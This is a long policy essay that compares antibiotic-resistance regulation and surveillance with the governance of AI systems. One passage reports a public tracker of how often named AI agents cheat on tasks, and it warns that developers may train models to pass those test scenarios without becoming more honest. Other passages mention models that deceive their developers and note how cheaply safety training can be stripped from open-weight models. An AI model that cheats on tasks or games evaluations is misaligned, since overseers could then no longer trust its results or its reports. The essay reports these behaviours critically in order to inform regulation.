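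Relying so heavily on vets has a weakness, because farmers pay them. *European perspectives on efforts to reduce antimicrobial usage in food animal production* notes that Dutch vets depend financially on their clients, and that younger vets in particular find it hard to refuse a farmer. Denmark's cap on profits from drug sales addressed part of this conflict of interest.

### China's colistin ban

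China acted on a single drug near the start of its supply chain. After the discovery of *mcr-1*, the resistance gene described in the first section, the agriculture ministry withdrew colistin as a feed additive. The withdrawal took full effect on 30 April 2017. Vets could still prescribe colistin for sick animals.

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the years before and after in *Changes in colistin resistance and mcr-1 abundance in Escherichia coli*. Production of the colistin additive fell from 27,170 tonnes in 2015 to 2,497 tonnes in 2018. CIDRAP's *Study finds short-term impact of China's ban on colistin for animals* (2020) gives the main results for resistance:

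| *E. coli* samples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant to colistin, pigs | 34.0% (2015–16) | 5.1% (2017–18) |
| Resistant to colistin, chickens | 18.1% (2015–16) | 5.0% (2017–18) |
| People carrying bacteria with *mcr* genes | 14.3% (2016) | 6.3% (2019) |
| Resistant to colistin, patients' infections | 1.7% (2015–16) | 1.3% (2018–19) |

The effect was large in animals and small in the infections doctors were treating. It also varied by place, and in twelve provinces colistin resistance in people rose, perhaps because Chinese hospitals started using colistin in 2017.

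Surveys at two points in time cannot show when a change began, so *Prevalence of mcr-1 in Colonized Inpatients, China, 2011–2019* (Shen, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) used hospital patients' stool samples to track carriage of mcr-1 month by month. Carriage peaked in October 2016, started to fall that November, when some farms reduced their use of colistin, and dropped steeply within a month of the full ban. It then settled at around 5%, compared with under 3% before late 2013.

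The timing makes the ban the most likely cause, but the gene's effect on bacteria also contributed. Carrying *mcr-1* slows many bacteria down, so others outcompete them once the drug is gone. Other versions of the gene slow bacteria less and could take its place. A later review, *Mobile Colistin Resistance (mcr) Gene-Containing Organisms in Poultry Sector*, pooled published samples and found a smaller drop in Chinese poultry, from nearly a fifth of *E. coli* carrying the gene before the ban to about an eighth afterwards.

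### Voluntary labels in the United States

The United States restricted antibiotic use on farms through drug labels. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the companies that sold medically important antibiotics for use in feed and water to remove growth promotion from the approved uses and to require a vet's authorisation for the remaining uses. All 26 companies agreed. Their compliance was voluntary, but the label changes bound farmers, because US law forbids using a drug in feed for a purpose not on its label.

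The change took full effect in January 2017. Sales of these drugs for farm animals fell by a third between 2016 and 2017, according to the FDA, then rose by 9% the year after. Vets may still authorise the drugs to prevent disease in animals that are not sick, so the substitution seen in Denmark could also happen in the US. The FDA's sales figures come from manufacturers and do not show what each farm uses, so the agency could not use them to run a yellow-card scheme.

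*Antibiotics and Animal Agriculture* (Anomaly, 2020) attributes the American shift to consumer demand for antibiotic-free meat and to the FDA's threats of regulation. It also warns that large producers can move to countries with weak rules. Denmark faced a similar problem with imported meat, which carried more resistant bacteria than Danish meat, and in 2006 it began to assess the safety of imports case by case.

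### Letters to English doctors

Rules for farms mostly restrict businesses. A doctor's decision about a sick patient is harder to cap, and England tried persuasion. *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,581 general practices to two groups. All of them were in the top fifth for antibiotic prescribing in their area. In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer sent every doctor in one group a letter saying that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices in the area. The letter suggested three ways to prescribe less, such as giving patients a prescription to use only if the illness persists.

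Over the next six months, those practices dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients, after adjustment for age and sex, and the others dispensed 131.3. The 3.3% difference was about 73,000 items. Printing and postage cost £4,335, or 6 pence per item avoided. The researchers then randomised the practices again and gave half of them posters and leaflets for patients, which had no detectable effect over the following months.

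If every high-prescribing practice had received the letter, national use would have fallen by about 0.85%. The trial did not measure resistance or patients' health. Later letters also reduced prescribing. *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices* (Gold, Sallis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2016–17 letter still cut it by 3.7%, and that an Australian version showing doctors their own figures cut it by 12.3%. Gold, Sallis and colleagues also tried adding a chart or a message about broad-spectrum drugs to the English letter, but neither made a difference. In Ontario, letters showing doctors their own figures cut prescribing by 5%, and *Mailed Audit and Feedback for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Masucci, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that undertreatment had harmed patients.

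Denmark's experience suggests that information does less without a comparison or a personal message. By 2007, Hammerum and colleagues judged that Denmark's restrictions on three drugs for animals had all worked. Of five reports warning doctors about trends in prescribing or resistance, one had worked, three had not and one was too recent to judge.

### Prescription laws without enforcement

Many countries have a prescription law much like Britain's Penicillin Act. In 2019, Auta, Hadi and colleagues pooled 38 studies from 24 countries and found that pharmacies supplied antibiotics without a prescription in 62% of cases.

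Selling antibiotics without a prescription saves the customer the cost of seeing a doctor and earns the pharmacist money, and no inspector is likely to compare stock with prescriptions. In England, a pharmacy has to submit the prescription to the health service to be paid, so it has a reason to keep honest records. Those records also made the letter trial possible. Where patients pay in cash, a government has to give pharmacies such a reason or send inspectors to thousands of shops. Strict enforcement can also deny treatment to people who have no doctor nearby.

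### What the effective rules had in common

| Measure | Point of control | Record of use | Consequence of ignoring it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish feed bans | Feed suppliers and farm industries | National sales | Illegal sale, for the banned drugs | Use down 54%, 1994–2001 |
| Danish yellow card | Pig farm | Sales to each farm | Inspections at the farmer's cost, limits on drugs | Use per pig down 25%, 2009–2011 |
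| Dutch benchmarks | Farm and vet | Sales to each farm | Duty to cut use, with public enforcement | Use down 56%, 2009–2013 |
| Chinese colistin ban | Makers and sellers of the additive | National production | Illegal sale | Production down 91%, 2015–2018 |
| US label change | 26 drug companies | National sales | Threat of regulation | Sales down a third, 2016–2017 |
| English letters | General practice | Prescriptions by practice | None | Prescribing down 3.3% in six months |
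| Unenforced prescription laws | Pharmacy | Often none | Rare | Sales without prescription in 62% of cases |

The results are not strictly comparable, since they cover different periods and measures, but the larger reductions came where officials dealt with few parties, had sales records and could impose or credibly threaten a penalty. Where some use was legitimate, they also needed a benchmark to tell heavy use from normal. *A Review of the Effectiveness of Current US Policies on Antimicrobial Use* identifies similar elements in Denmark and the Netherlands: strict, enforced rules, reduction targets, and surveillance that informed later rules. Both countries are rich and export a lot of meat, which gave them means and reasons to act that many other countries lack.

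### Points of control in AI

In AI, the nearest equivalent of a drug manufacturer is the developer. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed this threshold today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030; even 200 would be far fewer than the number of pig farms in Denmark.

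Cloud companies are more like feed mills. They rent computing power to many developers and deployers, and their bills record how much each customer buys, but not what for. Model-hosting services such as Hugging Face resemble pharmacies that hand out a product without asking who wants it. They can count downloads and remove a model, but they cannot retrieve copies already downloaded. Most phone users get chatbot apps from Apple's or Google's app store, so a rule for those two companies could keep an unsafe app off most phones, although people could still use the chatbot in a browser. Finally, large deployers such as employers, schools and social media platforms decide who encounters an AI system and what it may do to them.

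Existing laws concentrate on developers, and to a lesser extent on deployers:

| Law | Main duties | Outside check | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; assess and reduce risks for the most powerful ones | EU's AI Office can demand documents, test models and order fixes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
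| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and education | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% | December 2027; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models | No audit | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | No audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
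| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and reports; file a yearly disclosure statement | Yearly independent audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

All three state laws also require developers to report serious incidents, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the AI Office's new powers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the state fines. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

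Like the successful AMR rules, these laws cover few parties, but their benchmark is weaker. Danish officials set the number of doses at which a pig farm got a yellow card, whereas a developer under the state laws writes its own safety framework. Illinois can fine a company for failing to follow that framework, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, so a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one.

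The Illinois audit will at least test whether companies do what they promise. The auditor must get access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report. But the company hires the auditor, as Dutch farmers hire their vets. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law has rules on auditors' independence, and that a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee them. Auditors could then lose a license as well as a client.

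For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine would be $300 million, while the largest Illinois fine, $3 million, is less than three hours' revenue. For some companies, the AI Office's power to order changes to a model may matter more than any fine, just as the threat of losing access to drugs in feed and water could matter more than a fine to a pig farmer.

### Mass use and AI agents

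The obvious way to control mass use is through the developers of hosted chatbots, but the state laws do not do this. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and the other two laws follow much the same template. Harm that builds up over millions of ordinary conversations falls outside that definition, however large it becomes.

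The EU Act comes closer. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell users when they are talking to an AI system and to add marks, such as watermarks or metadata, to AI-generated content. Systems already on the market had until December 2026 to add the marks. The notice will probably do as little for a lonely person who already knows that the friend is a chatbot as the leaflets did in English waiting rooms. The marks are more promising because a forum like Stack Overflow could use them to filter out generated answers without relying on each reader's judgement. California's law on companion chatbots goes further. It requires protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people harmed by violations sue.

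Regulators could adapt Denmark's yellow card to companion apps. Companies would report what share of their users, and of their under-age users, talk to the app for several hours a day. A regulator would write to companies far above the average and order an outside review of any that did not improve. Companies might respond as Danish vets did and redefine what counts as companionship, so the regulator would have to set the definition and keep revising it. The harder problem is that nobody knows how much use is too much. Denmark acted on outliers without knowing the right number of doses, but its officials had good reason to think that fewer doses meant less resistance. The evidence that long conversations harm people is much less settled.

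For AI agents, the best point of control depends on how the harm arises. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office is the sole supervisor when one company makes both the model and the agent. It can order a correction, which suits a flaw that all the copies share. When agents from several companies do damage by interacting, a rule for any one developer may miss the problem, since each agent may behave properly on its own. The marketplace, bank or exchange where they interact sees all of them and can limit what they do there, much as a feed mill deals with many farms. The EU has delayed its high-risk rules, so deployers in sensitive fields will not face most of those duties for at least another year.

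### Open-weight models

Before release, an open-weight model has an identifiable developer, and the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. Smaller developers are exempt from the heaviest duties, and fining a foreign company with no assets in Illinois could be difficult. Even so, regulators can demand tests and documents at this stage, and in the EU they can order changes. People who alter the model later are much harder to regulate. As a rule of thumb, European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, and removing safety training takes a tiny fraction of that.

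The Danish and Dutch systems worked because they recorded use, and no such record exists once a model's weights are released. When China banned colistin as a feed additive, it let farmers use up additive made before the ban, but that stock was finite, and once colistin use fell, selection favoured bacteria without *mcr-1*. Downloaded models do not run out, and keeping a copy costs almost nothing. A ban on further distribution would stop the main sites from supplying new copies, but people could keep the copies they had and go on copying them privately.

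Hosting services and cloud companies could still limit the scale of use. Someone who wants to run a modified model for millions of customers usually needs rented computers, a website and a way to take payments, and a government can regulate the companies that supply them. Such rules could work for harms that grow with the number of users, such as those from a companion app built on an open model to avoid the rules for hosted ones. Like the avoparcin ban in chickens, they would make the problem much less common, though traces of it would remain for years. They would not stop harm that requires only one copy of the model.

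## Surveillance of use, resistance and harm

Denmark's yellow card scheme depended on a register of the drugs each farm received. Most governments have no register that detailed, and even a perfect one would not show how many infections are resistant or how many people die of them. Those figures come from laboratories and statistical models, and errors can enter at every step from the sick patient to the global estimate.

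### From one patient to a world total

Suppose a doctor suspects that a hospital patient with a fever has a bloodstream infection. The case will appear in the global figures only if the doctor takes a blood sample and a laboratory grows bacteria from it, identifies them and tests them against a set of antibiotics. Bacteria that keep growing above a certain concentration of a drug, called the breakpoint, count as resistant to it. The hospital then has to send the result to a national database, and the government has to pass the national figures to GLASS, the WHO system that covers people.

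WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections. Countries supplying data rose from 25 for 2016 to 104 for 2023, and those 104 have over 70% of the world's population. WHO adjusts the national figures for the make-up of each population and the amount of testing in each country, then estimates resistance for 93 combinations of infection, bacterium and drug.

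The widely quoted figure that "one in six" infections is resistant is the median of those 93 estimates, half of which lie between 3.5% and 39.5%. For gonorrhoea the median is 1 in 125, because resistance to four of the six usual drugs is below 1%. Yet 75% of gonorrhoea infections are resistant to ciprofloxacin, once a standard treatment. The single number is useful mainly for showing that the problem is large, but a doctor choosing a drug needs the separate figures.

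### Who gets tested

Many patients never give a sample. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 1.3% of clinical laboratories are designated to test for bacteria. Worldwide, 36% of countries told WHO in 2026 that they had a properly equipped national reference laboratory, less than half the share targeted for 2030. Only 48 of the 104 countries that sent data to GLASS had every part of the surveillance system that WHO recommends, such as laboratory quality checks.

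Where tests are scarce, doctors tend to keep them for patients who are very ill or whose first treatment has failed. In a hypothetical district, 1,000 people have urinary infections, 100 of which are resistant to the usual drug. Treatment fails in 80 of the resistant cases and, for other reasons, in 45 of the other 900. If the laboratory tests only the 125 failures, it finds that 64% are resistant, although the share among all 1,000 infections is 10%.

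The GLASS figures fit this pattern. Across 95 countries, those that tested fewer people reported much more resistance in bloodstream infections (r = −0.74). Some of that difference is probably real, since countries with few laboratories also tend to have weaker hospitals and sanitation. In *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report*, Gwen Knight, a professor at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, explains the model meant to correct for uneven testing. It uses the association between testing and resistance to predict what a country would find if it tested more people. But if the countries that test least really do have more resistance, the correction could remove part of a true difference along with the bias.

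Trends are somewhat easier to trust. Wider testing should add milder cases and lower the measured share of infections that are resistant, so Knight interprets a rise despite wider testing as a sign of a real increase in resistance. The clearest example is *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections. Its resistance to imipenem, a drug for severe infections, grew by about 15% a year between 2018 and 2023, fast enough to double in five years.

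Laboratories also follow different guidelines, with different thresholds (breakpoints) for resistance, so the same bacterium can be counted as resistant in one country's statistics and susceptible in another's. Naghavi and colleagues found that two-thirds of their resistance datasets contained only the laboratory's classification, without the measurement behind it.

### Counting use, resistance and deaths

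Use is the easiest of the three to measure. A government can ask a limited number of manufacturers, importers and wholesalers how many kilograms they sold, without testing patients or animals. WOAH's *Annual Report on Antimicrobial Agents Intended for Use in Animals* (2025) relies mainly on sales and import figures. Of the 194 participants WOAH invited, 157 replied and 111 gave quantities. WOAH divides the quantities by the estimated weight of the animals, because a country with more cattle will buy more drugs. WOAH's *Less antimicrobial use in animals* reports that use on this measure fell from 102 to 97 milligrams per kilogram between 2020 and 2022.

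Sales figures do not show which animals received a drug, or why. Regional totals can also conceal individual countries' use, since WOAH publishes a country's figures only if that country agrees. Eight participants still reported the use of colistin as a growth promoter ten years after WOAH's members had promised to phase out the practice, but the annual report does not name them. This confidentiality probably encourages countries to take part but protects those eight from public pressure.

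Even simple surveillance needs staff and computers. Among 55 member countries of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, about 60% send GLASS data on resistance and only 38% send data on use, according to AMR Insights' *Participation of South Centre Member Countries in the WHO GLASS* (2026). Just over 50 countries use FAO's system for resistance in food and farming, and WHO describes monitoring of resistant microbes and drug residues in the environment as limited.

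The total amount of antibiotics used is also a rough guide to harm. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* estimates that 10% lower use in people would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths caused by resistance each year, roughly 3% of the 1.14 million total. The estimate ranges from 7,400 to 110,000 depending on which drugs people cut back on, so the number of lives a country saves by cutting its consumption by a tenth could vary widely.

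### How the death estimates fill the gaps

Death certificates seldom record whether an infection was resistant, so Naghavi and colleagues had to build their totals from estimates of how many deaths involved sepsis, which kinds of infection led to it, which bacteria were responsible, how often those bacteria were resistant, and how much resistance raised the risk of dying.

An invented country with 100,000 deaths a year shows the arithmetic. If 20% of the deaths involve sepsis, 30% of those 20,000 come from bloodstream infections, and *E. coli* causes 20% of those, then *E. coli* bloodstream infections account for 1,200 deaths. Suppose that 40% of *E. coli* infections are resistant and that a resistant infection is 1.5 times as likely to kill. Half of the 1,200 deaths are then among patients with resistant strains, and these 600 are the deaths associated with resistance. A third of them, 200,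 would not have happened if the strains had been treatable. If the sepsis share had been 30%, the final figure would be 300, because an error in one step carries through the later steps.

The sepsis step has the thinnest data. It uses records of 149 million deaths from 23 of 204 countries, and about 57% of those deaths come from one North American country, almost certainly the United States. For 2010 to 2021, the data include 409 deaths from western sub-Saharan Africa and 28.5 million from North America. A regression model predicts the share of deaths that involve sepsis in countries without such records. Coverage is much better for resistance itself, with data from 161 countries.

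De Kraker and Harbarth (2022), in *Global burden of antimicrobial resistance*, doubted that the previous round of estimates, which used data from 16 countries for the sepsis step, had started from the right data. De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, had earlier objected to the famous forecast of 10 million deaths a year by 2050 because it projected unreliable current figures into the future. They wanted surveillance that covers whole populations.

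The estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor before AMR stopped being a major cause of death, but they are a much weaker measure of a particular government's progress. When a country has few records, its estimate mostly reflects the experience of other countries, so a successful policy there might hardly change it. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine reports in *Incomplete Antimicrobial Resistance (AMR) data in Africa* (2022) that Africa has both the highest estimated death rate from resistance, 27.3 per 100,000, and some of the poorest data.

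### A count that changed treatment

Surveillance is most useful when people have agreed in advance how to respond to the results. Since 1986 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has tested samples from the first 25 men diagnosed with gonorrhoea each month at clinics in selected American cities. The clinics take the samples before anyone knows whether the treatment will work, which avoids the bias in the invented district above.

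The CDC also had a rule of thumb to stop recommending a drug once more than about 5% of infections resisted it. It stopped recommending ciprofloxacin and related drugs for gonorrhoea first in Hawaii, then in California, and in 2004 for men who have sex with men. In the first half of 2006 the resistant share among heterosexual men reached 6.7%, and in April 2007 the CDC withdrew the recommendation for everyone. Doctors switched to another group of antibiotics. The sample was small and left out women, but it was collected regularly and the CDC could act on it.

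Counts are rarely linked to decisions in this way. O'Neill, Shafaque and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the governance gap*, collected 3,717 indicators that researchers and organisations use to judge national performance on AMR. Of these, 1,427 concerned surveillance and laboratories and only 22 concerned accountability, meaning who has to deliver a plan and what happens if they fail. Wernli, Jørgensen and colleagues (2017), in *Antimicrobial resistance*, argued that monitoring can help countries cooperate, because those that can see what others are doing have less reason to suspect them of free riding. That works only if the figures are public and comparable, and WOAH's national figures mostly are not.

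### What AI incident reports cover

Surveillance of AI harm has focused mainly on incidents. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects cases largely from press reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents automatically in news articles. Both are useful for learning how systems fail. They are weaker measures of how often systems fail because journalists write about the striking cases, which skews the data as it would in a laboratory that tested only the worst cases. An increase in entries could mean more harm, more use of AI or more press interest.

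New laws also require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

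The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. Suppliers of high-risk systems have a similar duty to report to national authorities.

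Outside these places, reporting is patchy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It defines an AI incident as an event that leads to consequences such as injury or loss of property. It also finds that effects on employment and education are building up gradually, and recommends sustained monitoring for such harms, which a register of events cannot provide.

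### Usage data, surveys and public tests

Companies that run chatbots on their own servers hold detailed records of use, but they publish little from them, and on their own terms. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a sample of conversations, so that no person had to read them. They classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, or about 340 million of the 18 billion messages users then sent each week.

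In October 2025 OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this meant some 1.2 million people. OpenAI chose the definition, the method and the date of publication, and outsiders could not repeat the count. Both figures are more than a year old, and no law requires the company to update them.

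Surveys can reach people regardless of which AI product they use. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Chatbots may make people lonely, or lonely people may turn to chatbots, and a single survey cannot show which.

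Testing AI models is the closest equivalent to laboratory testing for antimicrobial resistance. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Buyers can act on differences that large, and developers whose models cheat often have a reason to improve.

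The tracker does not measure the total amount of cheating in the world, which also depends on how much each model is used. A model that cheats in 0.8% of a million tasks cheats 8,000 times, while one that cheats in 50.9% of 10,000 tasks cheats only about 5,100 times. Agents may also face temptations to cheat more or less often in real work than in the scenarios. Once a ranking matters to customers, developers may train their models to pass those scenarios without making them more honest elsewhere, much as Danish vets switched brands to lower a farm's recorded doses.

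| What to count | Record for AMR | Nearest record for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Drug sales and prescriptions | Company logs, mostly private; surveys of users |
| Dangerous property | Laboratory tests of bacteria | Public tests of models, such as Gray Swan's |
| Harm | Modelled deaths | Incident reports, with no estimate for a whole population |

### Harms with no single event

Suppose that 10% of a country's 50 million chatbot users would be seriously lonely without chatbots, and that chatbots raise the figure to 11%. That is 500,000 more lonely people. None of them could file an incident report, because none could know whether they were among the 500,000 or the 5 million who would have been lonely anyway. Deaths caused by resistance are just as hard to identify individually, so in both cases the harm can be detected only by comparing rates.

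When someone uses an open-weight model to commit fraud or cause other harm, there is often nobody who both knows about it and has a duty to report it. The victim may not know that the message came from an AI system, let alone which one. The original developer cannot see what happens on someone else's computer, and a person who removed the model's safeguards will not volunteer the information. If a law requires developers to report the incidents they discover, most reports will therefore come from companies that keep good records of their own systems, and very few will concern modified copies.

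Incident reports work best for AI agents. If a shared flaw makes thousands of copies fail on the same afternoon, somebody will notice, and a report within 72 hours could protect others. Reports are less likely when agents from different companies cause harm by interacting, for example by slowly pushing up prices on a marketplace. Unless the marketplace combines the companies' logs, the only evidence is a price trend with many possible causes.

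Incident reporting is still useful because it can quickly reveal a new kind of failure, just as a single unusual hospital sample can reveal a new resistance gene. But a low number of reports is not evidence that diffuse harms are small.

### What counting exposure would require

Drug use is measured in agreed units, such as the daily dose or milligrams per kilogram of animal. Measuring the use of AI companions would also require a common unit, perhaps minutes of personal conversation per day, reported by age group and country. The statistics would also need to include the share of very heavy users, which a yellow card for companion apps would rely on.

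Company totals cannot be added together because some people may use more than one app. If 40% of teenagers use one app and 30% use another, the share that uses at least one could be anything from 40% to 70%. Only a survey of people can measure the overlap, and a survey is also the best way to find users of companions built on open-weight models. To estimate how much text such models add to the internet, researchers could randomly sample forum posts, reviews or news sites, much as others test sewage for resistance genes. The results would depend on how well they could recognise AI-generated text, which is hard when the text is unmarked.

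Measuring harm would require a random sample of the whole population, including people who don't use AI and people who haven't complained about it. To reliably detect a rise in loneliness from 10% to 11%, a survey would need about 15,000 people in each round. Gallup's sample was that large in total but averaged only about 1,000 people per country, too few to detect such a change in any one country.

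Researchers would also have to follow the same people for years to see whether heavy use comes before loneliness or after it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a shorter study of this kind, which followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less. The researchers assigned people at random to kinds of conversation but let them choose how long to talk, so the result does not prove that heavier use caused these differences.

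A marketplace where AI agents trade could require them to identify themselves and then review a random sample of their transactions, including those nobody has complained about. If one transaction in 1,000 went wrong in a particular way, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one such failure.

### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a pharmacist, and many would object to a government scheme that counted their conversations. Companies can count minutes of use without reading messages, but separating companionship from homework help requires examining what people wrote. Companies can classify messages by machine and release only totals, as Chatterji and colleagues did, and researchers can study content in more depth with volunteers who agree to share it. Figures by age are harder to obtain because companies would have to find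 out which users are children, and age checks collect more personal data from everybody.

Companies would object that usage figures reveal their market share and plans to competitors. WOAH's database suggests one compromise, in which companies report to a public body that publishes only totals. In AMR this has limited public pressure, but a regulator can act on an outlier without publicity. Danish officials, for example, knew which farms exceeded the limit and wrote to them directly.

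Voluntary publication also puts the more open company at a disadvantage. When OpenAI announced that over a million of its users might be too attached to its product, rivals that had published nothing attracted no such attention. A legal duty on every large provider to publish would remove that disadvantage. There is some precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying risks to society.

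Regulators would still have to check that companies count the same things. Medical laboratories check their own consistency by having a reference laboratory send them all identical samples and compare the results. A regulator could likewise write a few thousand test conversations, send them to every company and see how many each one classed as companionship. This would expose a company whose definition was too narrow to capture its problem, without the regulator seeing any real conversations.

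The surveys are more urgent than the company data, because companies can search old logs later, but researchers cannot go back in 2031 to interview teenagers as they were in 2026. By then it may also be hard to find people who do not use chatbots. Herbert Williams Smith similarly found it hard to find farms that did not use antibiotics only about three years after Britain allowed them in feed.

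## Capacity and money in low-income countries

Laboratories, surveys and inspectors cost money, and the countries where resistance does the most damage have the least to spend on them. Low- and middle-income countries have more than 80% of the world's people, and *Estimated undertreatment of carbapenem-resistant Gram-negative bacterial infections* (Mishra, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) puts their share of AMR deaths at nearly 90%. Health Policy Watch estimates that the risk of dying from AMR per person is 1.5 times as high there as in rich countries. The gap is much wider for small children. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that a child born in Africa is 58 times as likely as one born in a rich country to die of a drug-resistant infection before age five.

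Poverty adds to these deaths because dirty water and crowded wards help resistant strains spread, and patients who catch one often cannot get a test or a drug that works. It also limits what a government can do about either problem.

### Too little and too much

Many of these countries overuse antibiotics while some patients go without the ones they need. At the 2026 World Health Assembly, Zambia's delegation reported that resistance to some common antibiotics exceeded 80% in its large hospitals and that more than half of prescriptions were for Watch drugs, which call for more caution. The BBC's *Deadly superbugs thrive as access to antibiotics falters in India* describes both problems in India, where overuse breeds resistance while other patients die because they cannot get the drugs.

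The excess and the shortage mostly involve different drugs. Most of the excess is cheap antibiotics that people take for minor illnesses, often without a prescription. The shortage is worst for last-resort drugs, which hospitals give by drip to seriously ill patients.

Rules that reduce antibiotic overuse can make it harder for sick people to get treatment if the rules take effect before those people have another source of care. In a hypothetical district without a clinic, 1,000 people buy antibiotics from a market stall, and 50 of them have a bacterial pneumonia that kills a fifth of untreated patients and almost no treated ones. Closing the stall would prevent 950 useless courses but cause about ten deaths. If a clinic opened first and treated the 50, closing the stall would cause no extra deaths. Leaving informal sellers alone is also unsafe, because they may sell fakes. Health Policy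 Watch cites a 2023 UN estimate that fake antibiotics for childhood pneumonia kill 169,000 people a year in sub-Saharan Africa.

### How few patients get a drug that works

Mishra and colleagues tried to measure the shortage in eight countries. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a non-profit that develops antibiotics and tries to widen access to them, funded and led the study. The study covered infections with Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, that resist carbapenems. Hospitals use carbapenems when other antibiotics fail, so only a few drugs remain for these patients.

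Nobody had counted the infections, so the researchers estimated the number from deaths. Using the estimates by Naghavi and colleagues, they calculated that about 479,000 patients who needed one of the remaining drugs died in 2019. They assumed that 32% of such patients die, which implies about 1.5 million infections (479,000 ÷ 0.32). They then divided sales of the remaining drugs by the amount one patient needs, and found that the eight countries had bought enough for 103,647 patients, or 6.9% of those infected.

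| Country | Estimated infections, 2019 | Courses bought | Share of patients covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,066,000 | 83,468 | 7.8% |
| Pakistan | 118,000 | 4,124 | 3.5% |
| Brazil | 101,000 | 363 | 0.4% |
| Bangladesh | 83,000 | 802 | 1.0% |
| Egypt | 51,000 | 7,572 | 14.9% |
| Mexico | 38,000 | 5,634 | 14.9% |
| South Africa | 24,000 | 1,645 | 7.0% |
| Kenya | 16,000 | 39 | 0.2% |

The 6.9% estimate is probably too low. It relies on a 32% death rate that came mainly from treated adults in richer countries, and people without treatment die more often. If the true rate is higher, the same number of deaths implies fewer infections, so a larger share of patients were treated. Mishra and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a 60% death rate and the lowest plausible number of deaths, which raised the share to 14.2%. Including unrecorded sales raised it to 16.4%. But they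 also assumed that every course sold went to the right patient and that one drug was enough for each, which pushes the estimates up. Even at 16.4%, about five patients in six went without suitable treatment. This may have changed since 2019, and Brazil, for example, has begun to buy more.

The study covers only the infection and the drug, so it cannot show where patients drop out in between. Some never reach a hospital, and others reach one that has no laboratory or no stock. If 70% of patients reach a hospital, 30% of those get a test that identifies the bacterium, and 40% of those get the drug, 8.4% are treated. Supplying the drug to everyone who tests positive would raise that to only 21%, because most patients would still go undiagnosed. Mishra and colleagues want AMR programmes to track each step, as HIV programmes do with their "95–95–95" targets for diagnosis, treatment and viral suppression.

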